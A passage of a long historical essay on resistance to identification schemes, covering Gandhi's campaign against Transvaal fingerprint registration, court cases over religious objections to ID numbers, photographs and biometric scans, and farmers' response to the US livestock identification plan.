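The government answered that some Indians did lie. Smuts, the Transvaal's colonial secretary, counted 1,500 prosecutions in five years for entering without a permit or with a false one, according to Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament. Dominion's *Asiatics in South Africa* (1907) reported that Lord Selborne, Britain's high commissioner, thought fingerprints were necessary for a largely illiterate population and said that calling the law degrading was a gross exaggeration.

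The Transvaal's leaders were less sure about taking prints of all ten fingers. A British minister told Parliament that the premier, Louis Botha, hoped to find methods other than fingerprints (Hansard, 1907). In June 1907 Smuts asked his legal advisers whether the right thumbprint alone would do, provided that the courts would accept it. They replied that only ten prints were really safe. Breckenridge points out that nobody yet had a sound statistical argument that a single print was unique, and that courts were sceptical. The ten-print requirement, the most hated part of the scheme, therefore survived partly because lawyers doubted that a single print was safe as evidence.

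### The pledge and the deadline

The first protests were about women and children. A merchant, Haji Habib, told the colonial secretary that if an officer came to take his wife's fingerprints, "I will kill him there and then and die myself". By September 11, 1906, the government had dropped the requirement for women. That day, about 3,000 people met at the Empire Theatre in Johannesburg and pledged to go to jail rather than register.

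The pledge therefore cannot have been only about women, although Gandhi kept the danger to families at the centre of his campaign. He publicised the case of a woman called Punia, whom police took off a train at the border and forced to give ten fingerprints. He also wrote about a ten-year-old boy whose thumbprint did not match the one on file for his permit. A magistrate sentenced the boy to a £50 fine or three months in prison.

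One speaker at the theatre, Nanalal Shah, held up his existing certificate, which recorded his name, caste, height and thumbprint. "Is all this not enough?" he asked, and wondered whether the government now wanted to brand Indians on their foreheads. He was angry that the government wanted more from him, but he did not regret having given his thumbprint.

In November 1906 Gandhi took the case to London and showed Lord Elgin, the minister responsible for the colonies, his own certificate as proof that the existing system worked. Elgin observed that it already had a thumb mark. Gandhi's party replied that the thumbprint had been "a purely voluntary act" and that giving prints of all ten fingers was the real debasement. Elgin blocked the law but let the Transvaal's white leaders know that he would not block it if their own parliament passed it. The newly elected parliament did so in 1907.

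Registration opened in July. By early October fewer than 200 people had registered, according to the Dominion report, and Hansard records 409 applications by November 11. South African History Online's *Gandhi and the burning of passes* gives the final figure as 511 out of more than 13,000 Indians, or about 4%, but the 13,000 included women, whom the law no longer covered. A better comparison is with the 9,158 applications the government received in 1908, when Smuts said that practically every Asiatic in the country had applied. The 1907 total was less than 6% of that number.

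Not everyone who stayed unregistered did so freely. Dominion's *A Way Out* (1908) reported Smuts's claim that thousands would register if nobody intimidated them, and the claim had some basis. Volunteers picketed the permit offices, and the movement published the names of some who gave in. Gandhi later admitted that some people had privately threatened those who wanted to register, and that small traders feared offending the big merchants. Several leading men arranged for officials to register them in private houses late at night. But people who refused to register faced prison and deportation, so the figures for 1907 reflect pressure from both sides.

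### The compromise

Arrests began in earnest at the end of December. About 200 men had been imprisoned by the end of January, according to *Pioneers of Satyagraha*, a directory of the resisters named after Gandhi's word for non-violent resistance. Gandhi was one of them. On January 9, the day before he was sentenced, a cable from Pretoria reported his offer that every Indian would register within a month if the government made registration voluntary (Taranaki Daily News, *Indians and the Transvaal*, 1908).

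Smuts accepted at the end of the month. Indians had three months to register voluntarily, and Gandhi understood that the government would then repeal the Act. According to the Press Association's *Indians in the Transvaal* (1908), the settlement did not require fingerprints from educated people, property owners or anyone else who was easy to identify. Uneducated people still had to give them.

Many of Gandhi's supporters were baffled, so he wrote *Voluntary versus Compulsory Registration* (1908), an imaginary conversation between the editor of his newspaper and a doubtful reader. The editor compares registering to washing a friend's feet, which is honourable as a kindness but degrading under duress. The reader replies that the government will enforce the law against anyone who does not volunteer, so the choice is "tainted both with compulsion and self-interest". The editor answers that the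 Indians made the offer themselves and told the government that it could enforce the law if they failed to register.

This answer is reasonable for the leaders who made the offer, but much weaker for a street trader who had no part in it and would be subject to the Act if he did not volunteer. Smuts made a similar point to Gandhi, and Breckenridge agrees that those who did not volunteer had no secure legal position while the law stood.

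The reader also complained that the settlement protected the rich at the expense of the poor. Gandhi replied, as he had in Natal, that prints humiliate people who are easy to recognise and protect those who are not. But he now went further and defended giving all ten fingerprints, although a few months earlier he had called fingerprints fit only for criminals. He told Indians that fingerprints were scientific, would probably spread everywhere, and were "a thousand times better" than photographs because they could not offend anyone's religion.

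On February 10, 1908, Gandhi was walking to the registration office when Mir Alam Khan, one of a group of Pashtun former soldiers, stopped him and asked where he was going. Gandhi said he would give ten fingerprints, and offered to first get Khan a certificate with only two thumbprints. The men beat him with sticks and an iron bar. Gandhi declined to prosecute because his attackers believed he had "sold the community".

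The historian Maureen Swan thought that such people had struggled with Gandhi's idea of honour and wrongly attached it to the fingerprints. Breckenridge replies that Gandhi had spent months telling them that ten fingerprints were a mortal threat to their honour. Breckenridge's explanation is more convincing, because at a meeting before the assault a Pashtun had reminded Gandhi of his own words about criminals and asked how they fitted with his new advice.

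Most Indians followed the new advice. At the end of February, Gandhi reported that about 95% had given their prints. He had an interest in reporting success, but Smuts's figures for August support him. By then the registry had issued 7,773 certificates and rejected 1,214 applications, with 171 still to be decided.

### Burning the certificates

Smuts did not repeal the Act. *Asiatics in Africa* (Gisborne Times, 1908) reported that the government instead agreed to legalise the voluntary registrations and proposed to give trading licences only to people who had registered. Gandhi accused Smuts of breaking his promise, though he later accepted that Smuts might not have done so deliberately.

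On August 16, 1908, thousands of people gathered at a Johannesburg mosque and burned more than 2,000 certificates in an iron pot, roughly a quarter of those the registry had issued. Gandhi had assured his followers that they risked little by registering, since they could refuse to show their certificates if the government cheated them. He was wrong, because the registry still had their fingerprints, and officials could use them to identify anyone who refused to produce a certificate. Breckenridge concludes that people had no way to take their registrations back.

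The second campaign cost its supporters far more than the first. The entries in *Pioneers of Satyagraha* show how the government used ordinary business to enforce registration:

- Courts sent many street traders to prison for a few days, often with hard labour, for trading without a licence.
- A court fined Abdool Hamid Amir one shilling, and the auction of his goods cost him more than £17.
- Vardrajulu Arisan worked at a restaurant whose owner ordered him to register. He resigned and courted arrest.
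- Odhav Bhikha, a street trader, went to prison eight times before the government deported him in 1910.

The directory estimates that more than a third of adult Indian men went to prison in this phase. Its lists name only a fraction of the resisters, so they cannot confirm the estimate. Breckenridge writes that the opposition "collapsed utterly" in early 1909 and left a handful of committed resisters. Both accounts could be right if most of the prisoners served short sentences in 1908 and then stopped resisting.

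The movement drew mass support again in 1913, but over other grievances. A court had ruled non-Christian marriages invalid, and Natal imposed an annual £3 tax on former indentured labourers. About 40,000 workers went on strike against the tax, so they should not be counted as people who refused fingerprints. The settlement of 1914 abolished the tax and recognised Indian marriages. The fingerprint register survived, and after Gandhi left, Indians in the Transvaal lived under what Breckenridge calls "an almost perfect system of biometric identification and control".

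Gandhi had not yet disowned his fingerprints in February 1909. Lyon & Turnbull's *A Record of Gandhi's Peace Movement* describes a set from that month, which he inscribed as "what I gave voluntarily at the risk of my life". Later that year he wrote *Hind Swaraj*, which condemned modern machinery and Western civilisation. Breckenridge argues that Gandhi's part in building the register turned him against the modern state. The timing fits, but Gandhi was also translating John Ruskin's attack on industrial capitalism in those months, and Breckenridge himself traces much of *Hind Swaraj* to Ruskin.

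### What people were refusing

The government asked for roughly the same thing several times under different conditions, which makes it possible to test the explanations against each other.

| Period | What people had to give | On what terms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 to early 1906 | One thumbprint | By agreement | Nearly all Indians complied |
| July to late 1907 | Ten fingerprints | Under the Act, with penalties | 511 Indians registered |
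| February to May 1908 | Ten fingerprints, with exemptions | By agreement, with the Act in reserve | 9,158 people applied |

Racial targeting alone cannot explain these swings, because every round singled out Asians, but it could still have been a condition for the anger. In August 1907, Sir Henry Cotton, a member of Parliament who took the Indians' side, told Parliament that the grievance was less the law than the ten fingerprints. Winston Churchill, then a junior minister, replied that everyone must regret applying such a test to one race, but that he would not condemn fingerprinting, which he called a "highly scientific system" (Hansard, 1907).

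Cotton's account fits 1907 but not 1908, when most people gave fingerprints after all. Gandhi's dialogue suggests why the prints had seemed so important. He wrote that he had been glad when the government published the fingerprint rules, because they helped people see the law for what it was, and that only then did the struggle become "really exciting". The ten prints were a very effective way to rally people against a law that he opposed for other reasons, but Mir Alam Khan and his friends had come to oppose the law because of the prints themselves.

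Objection to compulsion best explains the table, since the response changed when the terms did. But in January 1908 Gandhi also began telling people to register, the well-off no longer had to give fingerprints, and everyone expected the Act to be repealed. The figures cannot be used to separate objection to compulsion from fear of prison, because a man with either motive would have registered that February, the first because he was no longer forced to and the second because he was relieved to have his leader's permission.

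Breckenridge's explanation centres on honour, especially the honour of men as protectors of their families. This explains why people who accepted Gandhi's account of the settlement could see giving ten fingerprints as an insult in December but a courtesy in February, and why those who rejected his account saw a betrayal. However, an explanation that can account for both refusing and registering is hard to prove wrong. Much of the evidence for it also comes from Gandhi's newspaper and the leaders' speeches, which are better evidence of what the leaders thought would motivate people than of why a particular street trader stayed away from the permit office.

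## Religious objections to numbers, photographs and scans

Gandhi told Indians in the Transvaal that fingerprints were better than photographs because they could not offend anyone's religion. People have since refused both on religious grounds. Believers in North America, Russia and Greece have also refused official numbers, badges with chips and hand scans, and some have gone without welfare, a driving licence or a job as a result.

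Much of the evidence comes from court judgments, which are unusually detailed because judges had to find out what the objector believed, what alternatives each side had offered and what harm an exception would do. But the judgments cover only people who were willing and able to sue, so they provide little evidence of how many others complied despite their objections.

### Three biblical passages

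Objectors most often cite a passage in Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. Chapter 13 describes a beast that makes everyone, rich or poor, take a mark on the right hand or the forehead. Nobody can buy or sell without this mark, which is the beast's name or the number of its name, 666. In chapter 14 an angel warns that whoever takes it will be tormented forever.

In *Missing the Mark*, a law-journal article that argues for religious exemptions, Conley explains that the Greek word for the mark of the beast in Revelation could mean a brand, or the seal with the Roman emperor's name on commercial documents. Modern believers who read the passage as prophecy mostly watch for any form of identification that people need to trade or work, rather than a literal brand. They have suspected Social Security numbers, fingerprints, hand scanners and implanted chips. Some Christians in north-east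 India have the same fear about Aadhaar.

Believers differ over how a modern system relates to the mark of the beast. Some think a particular number is the mark. Others think a scanner is only a forerunner of it, or that taking part would show loyalty to the wrong side. Showing that a scanner leaves nothing on the skin answers only the most literal version of the objection. Because believers expect the penalty for taking the mark to be eternal, a person who thinks a scan is probably harmless may still refuse it.

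In a second passage, 2 Samuel 24, King David orders a census of Israel's fighting men against his general's advice, and God sends a plague that kills 70,000 people. The text does not explain why the census was a sin, but a common reading is that David was trusting in the size of his army instead of in God. Readers who take the story as a general warning object to being counted at all, so changing the method of a uniqueness check would not resolve their objection. None of the court cases below was decided on the basis of this passage.

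The third objection rests on the second commandment, which forbids making a likeness of anything in heaven or on earth. Most Christians and Jews understand this as a ban on idols, but a few apply it to photographs. *Dennis v. Charnes* (1986), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, concerned a man whose religious assembly had about sixty members in the state. He had thrown away his driving licence and photo albums when he joined.

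### Social Security numbers

The Amish exemption from Social Security is based on an objection to insurance and only incidentally involves numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *Religious Objections to Use of Social Security Numbers on Tax Returns* (2000) explains that Congress exempts members of certain sects from self-employment tax if they conscientiously oppose insurance, give up the benefits, and belong to a sect that supports its own dependent members. The exemption form asks for a Social Security number, although the IRS has let exempt families leave out their children's numbers.

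In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an Amish employer still had to pay the tax on his Amish workers' wages. Congress exempted such employers six years later. But as of 2000 it had passed no exemption for people who objected to the number itself. (Amish farmers have separately objected to livestock tags.)

Stephen Roy, who was descended from the Abenaki, a Native American people, objected to the number itself. He and Karen Miller received welfare in Pennsylvania. Their daughter, Little Bird of the Snow, was two, and they refused to give officials a Social Security number for her. The state stopped her cash and medical benefits and moved to reduce the household's food stamps. According to the judgment in *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), Roy believed that people needed control over their own lives to become holy, and that a unique number whose uses his daughter could not control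 would "rob the spirit" from her. The Los Angeles Times' *Indian Is Fighting for a Child's Soul* quotes him as saying that officials who identify people by such numbers "rob them of their uniqueness".

As a compromise, the trial judge suggested deriving a number from the sound of the girl's name. Roy saw "a lot of good" in this but turned it down because the new number would still identify her uniquely. He objected to uniqueness, which is what makes such numbers useful. A personhood credential might have troubled him too, since its issuer still needs something unique about each person.

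On the last day of the trial, an official discovered that the girl had been given a number at birth. The government argued that, by Roy's own account, the harm had already been done. Roy returned to the witness stand and said that only using the number would rob her spirit. The justices who later heard the case did not question his sincerity, though a sceptic could find his answer convenient.

The first of two questions before the Supreme Court was whether Roy could stop the government from using a number it already had. Eight of the nine justices said no. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Roy might as well object to the "size or color of the Government's filing cabinets". On this view, religious freedom limits what officials can make believers do but gives believers no say over how officials keep their own records.

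The second question was whether the government could require Roy to supply the number himself to receive benefits. Burger thought it could, because the rule was neutral, applied to every applicant and was a reasonable way to prevent fraud. The Congressional Research Service described this as the Court's holding, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor counted five justices who would have required an exemption if the question still needed deciding. One of the five, Harry Blackmun, thought the discovery that a number already existed might have settled the dispute. Roy therefore lost his challenge to the government's record-keeping, but the Court did not decide whether he had to supply the number.

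The general test changed in 1990, when the Supreme Court decided in *Employment Division v. Smith* that a neutral law that applies to everyone usually needs no religious exceptions. Congress disliked this result and passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act in 1993. Under the Act, a government that burdens somebody's religion must show that it is pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Court later ruled that Congress could not impose this test on the states, so the Act now binds only the federal government.

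The parents in *Miller v. Commissioner* (2000), who believed that Social Security numbers were the mark of the beast, lost even under the stricter test. They wanted to claim tax relief for their two children using other numbers. The Tax Court accepted that requiring Social Security numbers burdened their religion, but ruled against them because officials needed one series of unique numbers to check claims against each other. The government had good evidence that the numbers helped prevent false claims. After Congress began to require them for dependants aged five and over, taxpayers claimed 7.5 million fewer dependants in 1987 than in 1986. Some of the missing dependants may have been real children whose parents had not got them a number, but many had probably never existed or had been claimed on two returns.

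### Driving licences without a photograph

Frances Quaring would not let Nebraska photograph her for a driving licence because of how she read the second commandment. She kept no pictures of her wedding or family, had no television, and blacked out the pictures on food labels or tore the labels off. Members of the Pentecostal church she attended did not share her reading. In *Quaring v. Peterson* (1984), the Eighth Circuit held that a belief can be religious even if other members of the believer's church do not share it. Quaring also needed to drive, because she managed a herd of cattle and kept books for a business ten miles away.

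The case predates *Smith*, so Nebraska had to show a compelling reason for refusing her. It argued that police needed a quick way to identify drivers. Two of the three judges were unconvinced, partly because the state already issued learner's permits, farm machinery permits and some temporary licences without photographs.

The dissenting judge replied that those permits were limited, whereas Quaring wanted a full licence. He was right that an officer at the roadside could not tell from her licence whether it was hers. But the majority considered how much harm it would do to exempt Quaring and the few people like her, while he considered how useful photographs were in general. Objectors do much better under the majority's approach, since exempting one person rarely endangers a whole system.

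In *Jensen v. Quaring* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court split evenly, which left Quaring's victory standing but created no national rule. A trial judge later applied the same test to Andy Slabaugh, who did not want the federal government to photograph him, and decided that public safety outweighed his objection (*United States v. Slabaugh*, 8th Cir. 1988). The Maryland Attorney General (1994) advised that the state did not have to offer licences without photographs. Governing's *Bare Necessity* later reported that states were ending religious exemptions because of security concerns.

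The Canadian province of Alberta introduced photographs on driver's licences in 1974 and exempted religious objectors until 2003. Carters' *Church Law Bulletin No. 27* reports that 453 exemptions were in effect at the end of that period, 250 of them held by Hutterites, a Christian group that lives in self-sufficient farming colonies. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), members of the Wilson Colony believed that the second commandment forbade them from willingly having their picture taken. A member who did so might have to stand during religious services.

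Alberta ended the exemption because it was introducing facial recognition. The software compared each applicant's photograph with the one on file under the same name to confirm that both showed the same person. It also ran a uniqueness check, comparing each new applicant's photograph with all those in the database to find out whether the applicant already had a licence under another name.

The province offered to put the photograph in a sealed envelope, or to leave it off the licence and keep it only in the database. The colony refused both offers because its members objected to being photographed, not just to keeping the photograph. It proposed a licence with no photograph, marked "Not to be used for identification purposes".

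An appeal judge, Frans Slatter, suggested that if the commandment forbade only willing photography, a legal requirement to be photographed might make the disobedience less serious. Gandhi had argued the opposite, that giving fingerprints was honourable if done freely and degrading if compelled. Slatter's argument is weak, because people in Alberta could refuse the photograph by going without a licence, so those who were photographed had still chosen to be.

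The colony won in two lower courts but lost four to three in the Supreme Court of Canada. Canadian courts ask whether a limit on religious freedom has an important purpose, helps achieve it, restricts freedom as little as reasonably possible, and does more good than harm. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin found that exemptions would leave gaps that impostors could use. She also thought the colony could find other transport at some cost, so its members still had a meaningful choice about their religion.

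Justice Rosalie Abella answered that Alberta had no evidence of harm from 29 years of exemptions. More than 700,000 people in the province were already missing from the database because they had no licence, so the absence of 250 Hutterites seemed to make little difference.

McLachlin better explained how fraud would work. An impostor who applies for an ordinary licence in an unlicensed person's name must still be photographed, and the software may find that he already has another licence, but an impostor who renews a photo-free licence in a Hutterite's name avoids that search. Abella was more convincing on the size of the problem, since only a few hundred names could be used this way and the colony's proposed marking would have made a stolen licence much less useful.

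### A finger scan for welfare and a chip for school

In February 1996 Liberty Buchanan and Kenneth Urbach learned that to keep receiving welfare they would have to let officials in Broome County, New York, scan both their index fingers. The scans were meant to catch people who claimed twice. Buchanan testified that the scan "may be" the mark of the beast, and that if she took the mark "I would be damned". She thought the mark involved a laser inserting a chip into the hand.

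The two sides in *Buchanan v. Wing* (FindLaw) came close to agreeing. The couple offered to give fingerprints in ink or clay, but the department said it had no workable way to transfer them to its system. Buchanan then offered to have only her left index finger scanned, but withdrew the offer after the department accepted it. The department stopped benefits for the whole family, including four children, because its rules treated a household as a single case.

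An appeals court upheld the decision in 1997. The judges noted that the machine took a video image, used no laser and left no mark. Buchanan had never seen one in use. She did not mind photographs or ink prints, and she collected her benefits from a device like a cash machine. New York judges later ruled the same way in a case they called "strikingly similar". That case is also on FindLaw.

The judges had a point, because Buchanan's objection, as she explained it, depended partly on a mistake about the machine. A clear explanation of the technology might have persuaded her. But it would not answer the objection of someone who understands the scanner and still believes that using it is a step towards the mark, and courts generally refuse to decide whether such a belief is good theology.

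The benefits of the scans were also doubtful. *Finger imaging given a thumbs down* (2000) reported that a study for the state had found no effect on how many applicants were approved or how many recipients dropped out. This is evidence against a large effect on fraud, and it also suggests that few people left welfare to avoid the scan. *Governor Cuomo Announces New York State to End Finger Imaging Requirement* (Montgomery, 2012) reported in May 2012 that the state would end finger imaging for food stamps. The governor wanted to remove an obstacle for the 1.4 million New Yorkers who were eligible for food stamps but did not receive them. The change also helped religious objectors, who did not have to prove their sincerity to benefit from it.

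The school case began when two schools in San Antonio, Texas, with about 4,200 students between them, tried out new identity badges. The badges contained radio chips that let staff follow students' movements around the buildings. Andrea Hernandez, aged 15, refused to wear one. Her father said it would be the mark of the beast, and also objected on religious grounds to the school tracking her. The district offered her a badge without the chip, but the family said wearing it would make her appear to support the programme (Religion Clause, 2013).

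In January 2013 a federal judge refused to block the school's policy while the case continued. The judge treated the badge as a neutral requirement for all students (Walsh, 2013, *Judge Rejects Challenge to Student-Tracking Chips*). The district could therefore move Hernandez from her specialist science school to an ordinary high school (My San Antonio, *Lawsuit against Northside ISD tracking system rejected*). The district stopped using the chips later that year.

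The chipless badge prevented tracking, but she still had to choose between appearing to approve of the system and standing out as its opponent. An online service that marks verified accounts could create a similar problem by letting objectors join another way but showing everyone that they had done so.

### Why Consol lost

Beverly Butcher, an evangelical minister, had worked for the mining company Consol Energy for 37 years when it introduced a hand scanner at his West Virginia coal mine in 2012 to record working hours. According to Burr & Forman's *Mining company doomed in resurrected 'mark of the beast' lawsuit*, Butcher accepted that the scanner did not give him a number or a mark, but he called it "a device leading up to that time" and feared that using it would identify him with the Antichrist.

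Managers told Butcher to scan his left hand instead of his right, presumably because Revelation puts the mark of the beast on the right. He asked for a few days, prayed and reread the Bible, and said that he could not use either hand. The company gave him its disciplinary rules, which called for suspension with intent to dismiss after a fourth missed scan, and he retired under protest.

Butcher then learned from his union that Consol had let two workers with injured hands type their personnel numbers on a keypad. The company had approved this for them and refused it for Butcher in the same email, which included the line "Let's make our religious objector use his left hand". A company witness agreed that letting him use the keypad would have cost nothing.

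The case was brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which requires employers to accommodate a worker's religion unless this causes undue hardship. Consol did not dispute that Butcher was sincere, but argued that his beliefs did not conflict with using the scanner. The Fourth Circuit replied that neither judges nor an employer could correct his understanding of scripture. Consol could not claim undue hardship either, because it had already given other people the same alternative at no cost. The court upheld the verdict for Butcher in *EEOC v. Consol Energy, Inc* (2017), and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in February 2018. He received $586,860, including $150,000 for harm other than lost pay and benefits, according to the EEOC's *Court Awards Over Half Million Dollars Against Consol Energy/Consolidation Coal* (2015).

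The two injured miners were unable to use the scanner, whereas Butcher refused on principle. Once an employer has built an alternative for people who can't use a scanner, it is hard to justify withholding it from those who refuse to. Burger had made a related point in *Bowen v. Roy*, writing that if a government considers individual requests for exceptions, turning down the religious ones suggests discrimination. This reasoning unfortunately gives an organisation that fears religious claims an incentive to make no exceptions, even for injured people, although disability law limits how far it can go.

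Butcher would have won under almost any test, because the keypad was free. The Supreme Court made less clear-cut cases easier for workers to win in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which concerned a postal worker who would not work on Sundays. For decades, many courts had excused employers from any accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount. The justices unanimously rejected this reading and held that an employer must show a substantial burden in the context of its whole business. Before *Groff*, an employer might have defeated a claim by showing that a separate way to clock in would cost a few hundred dollars. A large mining company would now have difficulty calling that substantial, though a very small firm still might.

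The ruling does not help religious objectors when another law requires the information. Conley discusses *Yeager v. FirstEnergy* (2015), in which an Ohio man lost his case after refusing to give a Social Security number to a prospective employer, which needed it for federal tax purposes. Title VII also does not cover relations between a website and its users, but it could matter for World's Zoom product. If an American employer required staff to visit an Orb and a worker refused on religious grounds, the employer would have to offer another way to verify the worker or show that doing so would be a substantial burden.

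### When church leaders call a number harmless

Around 2000, Russia's tax authorities were assigning each taxpayer a number. Many Orthodox believers feared that these numbers or the barcodes on official forms contained 666. The Holy Synod, which governs the Russian Orthodox Church, responded in March 2000 that no outward sign could harm a believer who had not knowingly renounced Christ. In February 2001 the church's theological commission concluded that accepting a tax number was neither a sin nor a question of faith.

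Some monks and parish priests continued to preach against the numbers, and many believers still refused them. People who expect the Antichrist to deceive the church may even see a reassuring bishop as part of the deception. Endorsements from religious leaders can therefore help hesitant people without ending principled refusal.

As a limited concession, the Russian tax code lets people who do not run a business leave the number off their returns and give personal details instead, such as name, date of birth and passport. The authorities still keep a number for them internally. The objectors got roughly what O'Connor would have given Roy, in that they did not have to supply the number but could not stop officials from using it. The European Court of Human Rights rejected an application from a group of believers who complained about the numbers in *Skugar and Others v. Russia* (2009).

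Greece had a similar dispute more recently. It began issuing identity cards with chips in 2023, and in 2025 introduced a personal number for dealing with public bodies, built around each citizen's existing tax number. Protesters, including priests and monks, marched in Athens. Some cited the mark of the beast and others cited surveillance, so they should not all be counted as religious objectors.

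Greek church leaders have sometimes been the moderating side, but in 2000 the archbishop led the opposition when the government removed the holder's religion from identity cards. The church said it had collected about three million signatures, but the government did not give way. The signatories wanted the card to record more about them, so they were not refusing identification.

### Do exemptions invite fraud or endless claims?

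Officials usually give two reasons for refusing exemptions: cheats will use them, and the requests will never end. Burger imagined a believer in Norse mythology who refused to file a tax return on a Wednesday because it is named after the god Woden. Nebraska's lawyers warned that exemptions would be available virtually on demand.

Alberta's experience is the best evidence that allowing exemptions does not lead to endless claims. After 29 years, the province had 453 exempt drivers. The registrar could turn requests down, so more people may have applied, but a very large number of claims seems unlikely.

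The exemptions in these cases were also unattractive to most people who did not share the beliefs. The Amish give up Social Security benefits, and the Hutterites asked for a licence they could not use as identification. Quaring could prove her sincerity because she lived without pictures, which few people would do to avoid a licence photograph. An exemption that is less convenient than the standard procedure discourages false claims, provided the inconvenience does not become a punishment.

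The danger of fraud depends on what the alternative can still establish.

| Case | Alternative in dispute | What it could still establish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bowen v. Roy* | Matching records by name, birth date and parents' names | Who the child was, with more work | Left open |
| *Miller v. Commissioner* | Numbers from a different series | Who the children were, but not through the usual cross-checks | Parents lost |
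| *Quaring v. Peterson* | Licence without a photograph | That Quaring had a licence, but not that the driver was Quaring | Driver won |
| *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren* | Licence without a photograph, not valid as identification | That the named person had a licence | Colony lost |
| *Buchanan v. Wing* | Prints in ink or clay | Whether she had enrolled before, if the system could read them | Family lost |
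| *A.H. v. Northside* | Badge without a chip | Who the student was, but not where | Student lost |
| *EEOC v. Consol Energy* | Personnel number on a keypad | Which number somebody typed, but not who typed it | Worker won |

Quaring and Butcher won largely because the other side already tolerated similar gaps for other people. Buchanan, who lost, is a partial exception to this pattern, since New York excused people from its rules for "good cause", but the judges did not think she had shown any. The strength of the alternative does not explain the results. Butcher's keypad was one of the weakest alternatives, since a colleague could have typed his number, while Buchanan's ink prints might have preserved the uniqueness check.

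The cases also do not support a single answer about fraud. The tax authority had strong evidence that numbers for dependants prevented false claims, while New York had little evidence that finger scans did. Even a rule that prevents a great deal of fraud may still work with a few exceptions. The trial court in Roy's case thought that exempting him might let "one or perhaps a few individuals" obtain benefits fraudulently, and called the prospect remote. Burger answered that the government need not tolerate even a slight risk. Almost no exemption could meet that standard, since every alternative in the table carries some risk.

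Online services have more reason to worry than Nebraska did. Quaring had to appear in person, and a judge could ask about her home. An AI program can write thousands of different letters that sound as heartfelt as Butcher's, so a website that accepted written statements of belief would soon admit fake accounts. Asking for stronger evidence would make real objectors reveal their faith and home life to a service that is only meant to check whether they are human.

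An alternative route with its own limit per person avoids both problems. A service that normally requires an iris scan could also accept a credential from an issuer that checks passports, without asking why anyone prefers it, although this would let some cheats have a second account. The alternative would suit people who object only to scanning the body, but not the Hutterites, who object to the passport photograph, or Roy, who did not want his daughter to have a unique identifier of any kind.

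## Livestock tags and farm numbers in the United States

In 2004 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) set out to number every farm that kept livestock, tag the animals and record their movements. It abandoned the plan in 2010, when only about 36% of farms had registered. Some Amish farmers refused because they feared the mark of the beast, as Buchanan and Butcher had, but most of the opposition came from cattle ranchers, who were worried about money, privacy and federal power.

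### How the system was meant to work

On December 23, 2003, a dairy cow in Washington State tested positive for mad cow disease. The Congressional Research Service's *Animal Disease Traceability* (2024) reports that officials took 14 days to confirm that the cow, which wore a metal ear tag, came from a herd in Canada. By then 53 countries had banned American cattle and beef. The lost exports cost the industry an estimated $3.2 billion to $4.7 billion over the next year. USDA had been drafting a tracing system since 2002 and sped up the work after the case.

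The result was the National Animal Identification System, which had three steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Animal Identification and Traceability*:

1. Farmers would register each place where they kept livestock. The register recorded a contact person, a phone number, the address or map coordinates, and the type of operation. Each place received a seven-character number, which stayed with the land when the owner sold it.
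2. Each animal would get a 15-digit number, usually on an ear tag. Animals that spend their lives in one batch, as most chickens and pigs do, could share a group number.
3. Whenever an animal moved to another farm or a market, someone would report its number, the number of the place and the date.

If a cow fell ill, officials could then look up where it had been and which animals it had met there. USDA wanted to be able to do this within 48 hours.

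Tracking livestock also reveals information about their owners. Under the USDA plan, states and private companies were to hold the records of animal movements, while USDA kept a register of farms with the names and phone numbers of the people who ran them. Movement reports would also show how many animals a farmer bought and sold. The Congressional Research Service suspected that some farmers worried about this without saying so, because they had reported fewer animals to the tax authorities than they owned. According to Mother Earth News, a magazine popular with smallholders, the 2005 draft covered any place with even one farm animal, including a back yard, so a family with a few hens would have their home on the register. Zanoni (2006), in *National Animal Identification System*, presented the plan as a threat to the freedom that had drawn people to rural life.

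### Who registered

USDA's draft plan of May 2005 would have made its animal identification system mandatory by January 2009. In April 2006 the department called the system voluntary, but said it might require participation if too few farmers joined. That August, after complaints from producers and religious groups, the agriculture secretary promised that it would stay voluntary at the federal level. Farmers had good grounds to suspect that a voluntary register would become compulsory, since the government had published a timetable for it. States could still pass their own laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Farmers fear a barnyard Big Brother* described states enforcing registration heavy-handedly, sometimes with the help of sheriff's deputies.

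By May 2007, 27.5% of farms had registered, according to *National Animal Identification System* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By September 2009, 36.9% had, or 531,284 of an estimated 1.44 million. Food Safety News' *NAIS Dead, Food Safety Not A Goal* reported that Congress had provided about $142 million by then, of which USDA said it had spent $120 million. USDA thought tracing would work properly only if it covered at least 70% of the animals of a species.

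Registration rates varied widely between states. New York had registered 88% of its farms, Texas 18% and Montana 9%, while New Hampshire had registered 61 of its 2,277 farms. Wisconsin, where registration was compulsory, had a rate of 122% because USDA had underestimated the number of farms there. The differences between species were just as large. The costs below are annual estimates from a 2009 study led by Kansas State University, and they assume full participation.

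| Species | Farms registered | Estimated cost per animal |
|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 95% | $0.001 |
| Sheep | 95% | $1.07 |
| Pigs | 80% | $0.06 |
| Goats | 60% | No estimate |
| Horses | 50% | $13.09 |
| Cattle | 18% | $4.97 |

About 84% of farms with poultry, sheep, pigs or goats had registered. Cattle farms registered at a lower rate, which reduced the overall rate because nearly three quarters of the farms, excluding horses, kept cattle.

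Ranchers complained that the system favoured big companies, and the estimated costs partly support their complaint. A company with 100,000 chickens would have paid about $100 a year, because the birds could share group numbers. A rancher with 50 cattle would have paid $165 to $261, or $3.30 to $5.22 per cow, for tags and tagging alone, according to the *Overview Report of the Benefit-Cost Analysis of the National Animal Identification System* (2009) from APHIS, USDA's animal health agency. Within the beef business, farms that breed calves would have paid $4.22 per animal, while the feedlots that fatten them would have paid $0.51.

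Cost can't fully explain why farms didn't register, because registration was free and 82% of cattle farms still had not done it. Horses would have been the most expensive animals to identify, yet half of the places that kept them had registered. Many ranchers probably stayed off the register because they expected tags to come next, and others must not have got round to it. The high rate for sheep may not show enthusiasm, since a disease programme already required official identification for sheep that crossed state lines. Overall, 63% of farms had not registered, but nobody counted how many of their owners had refused to.

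### The case for tracing

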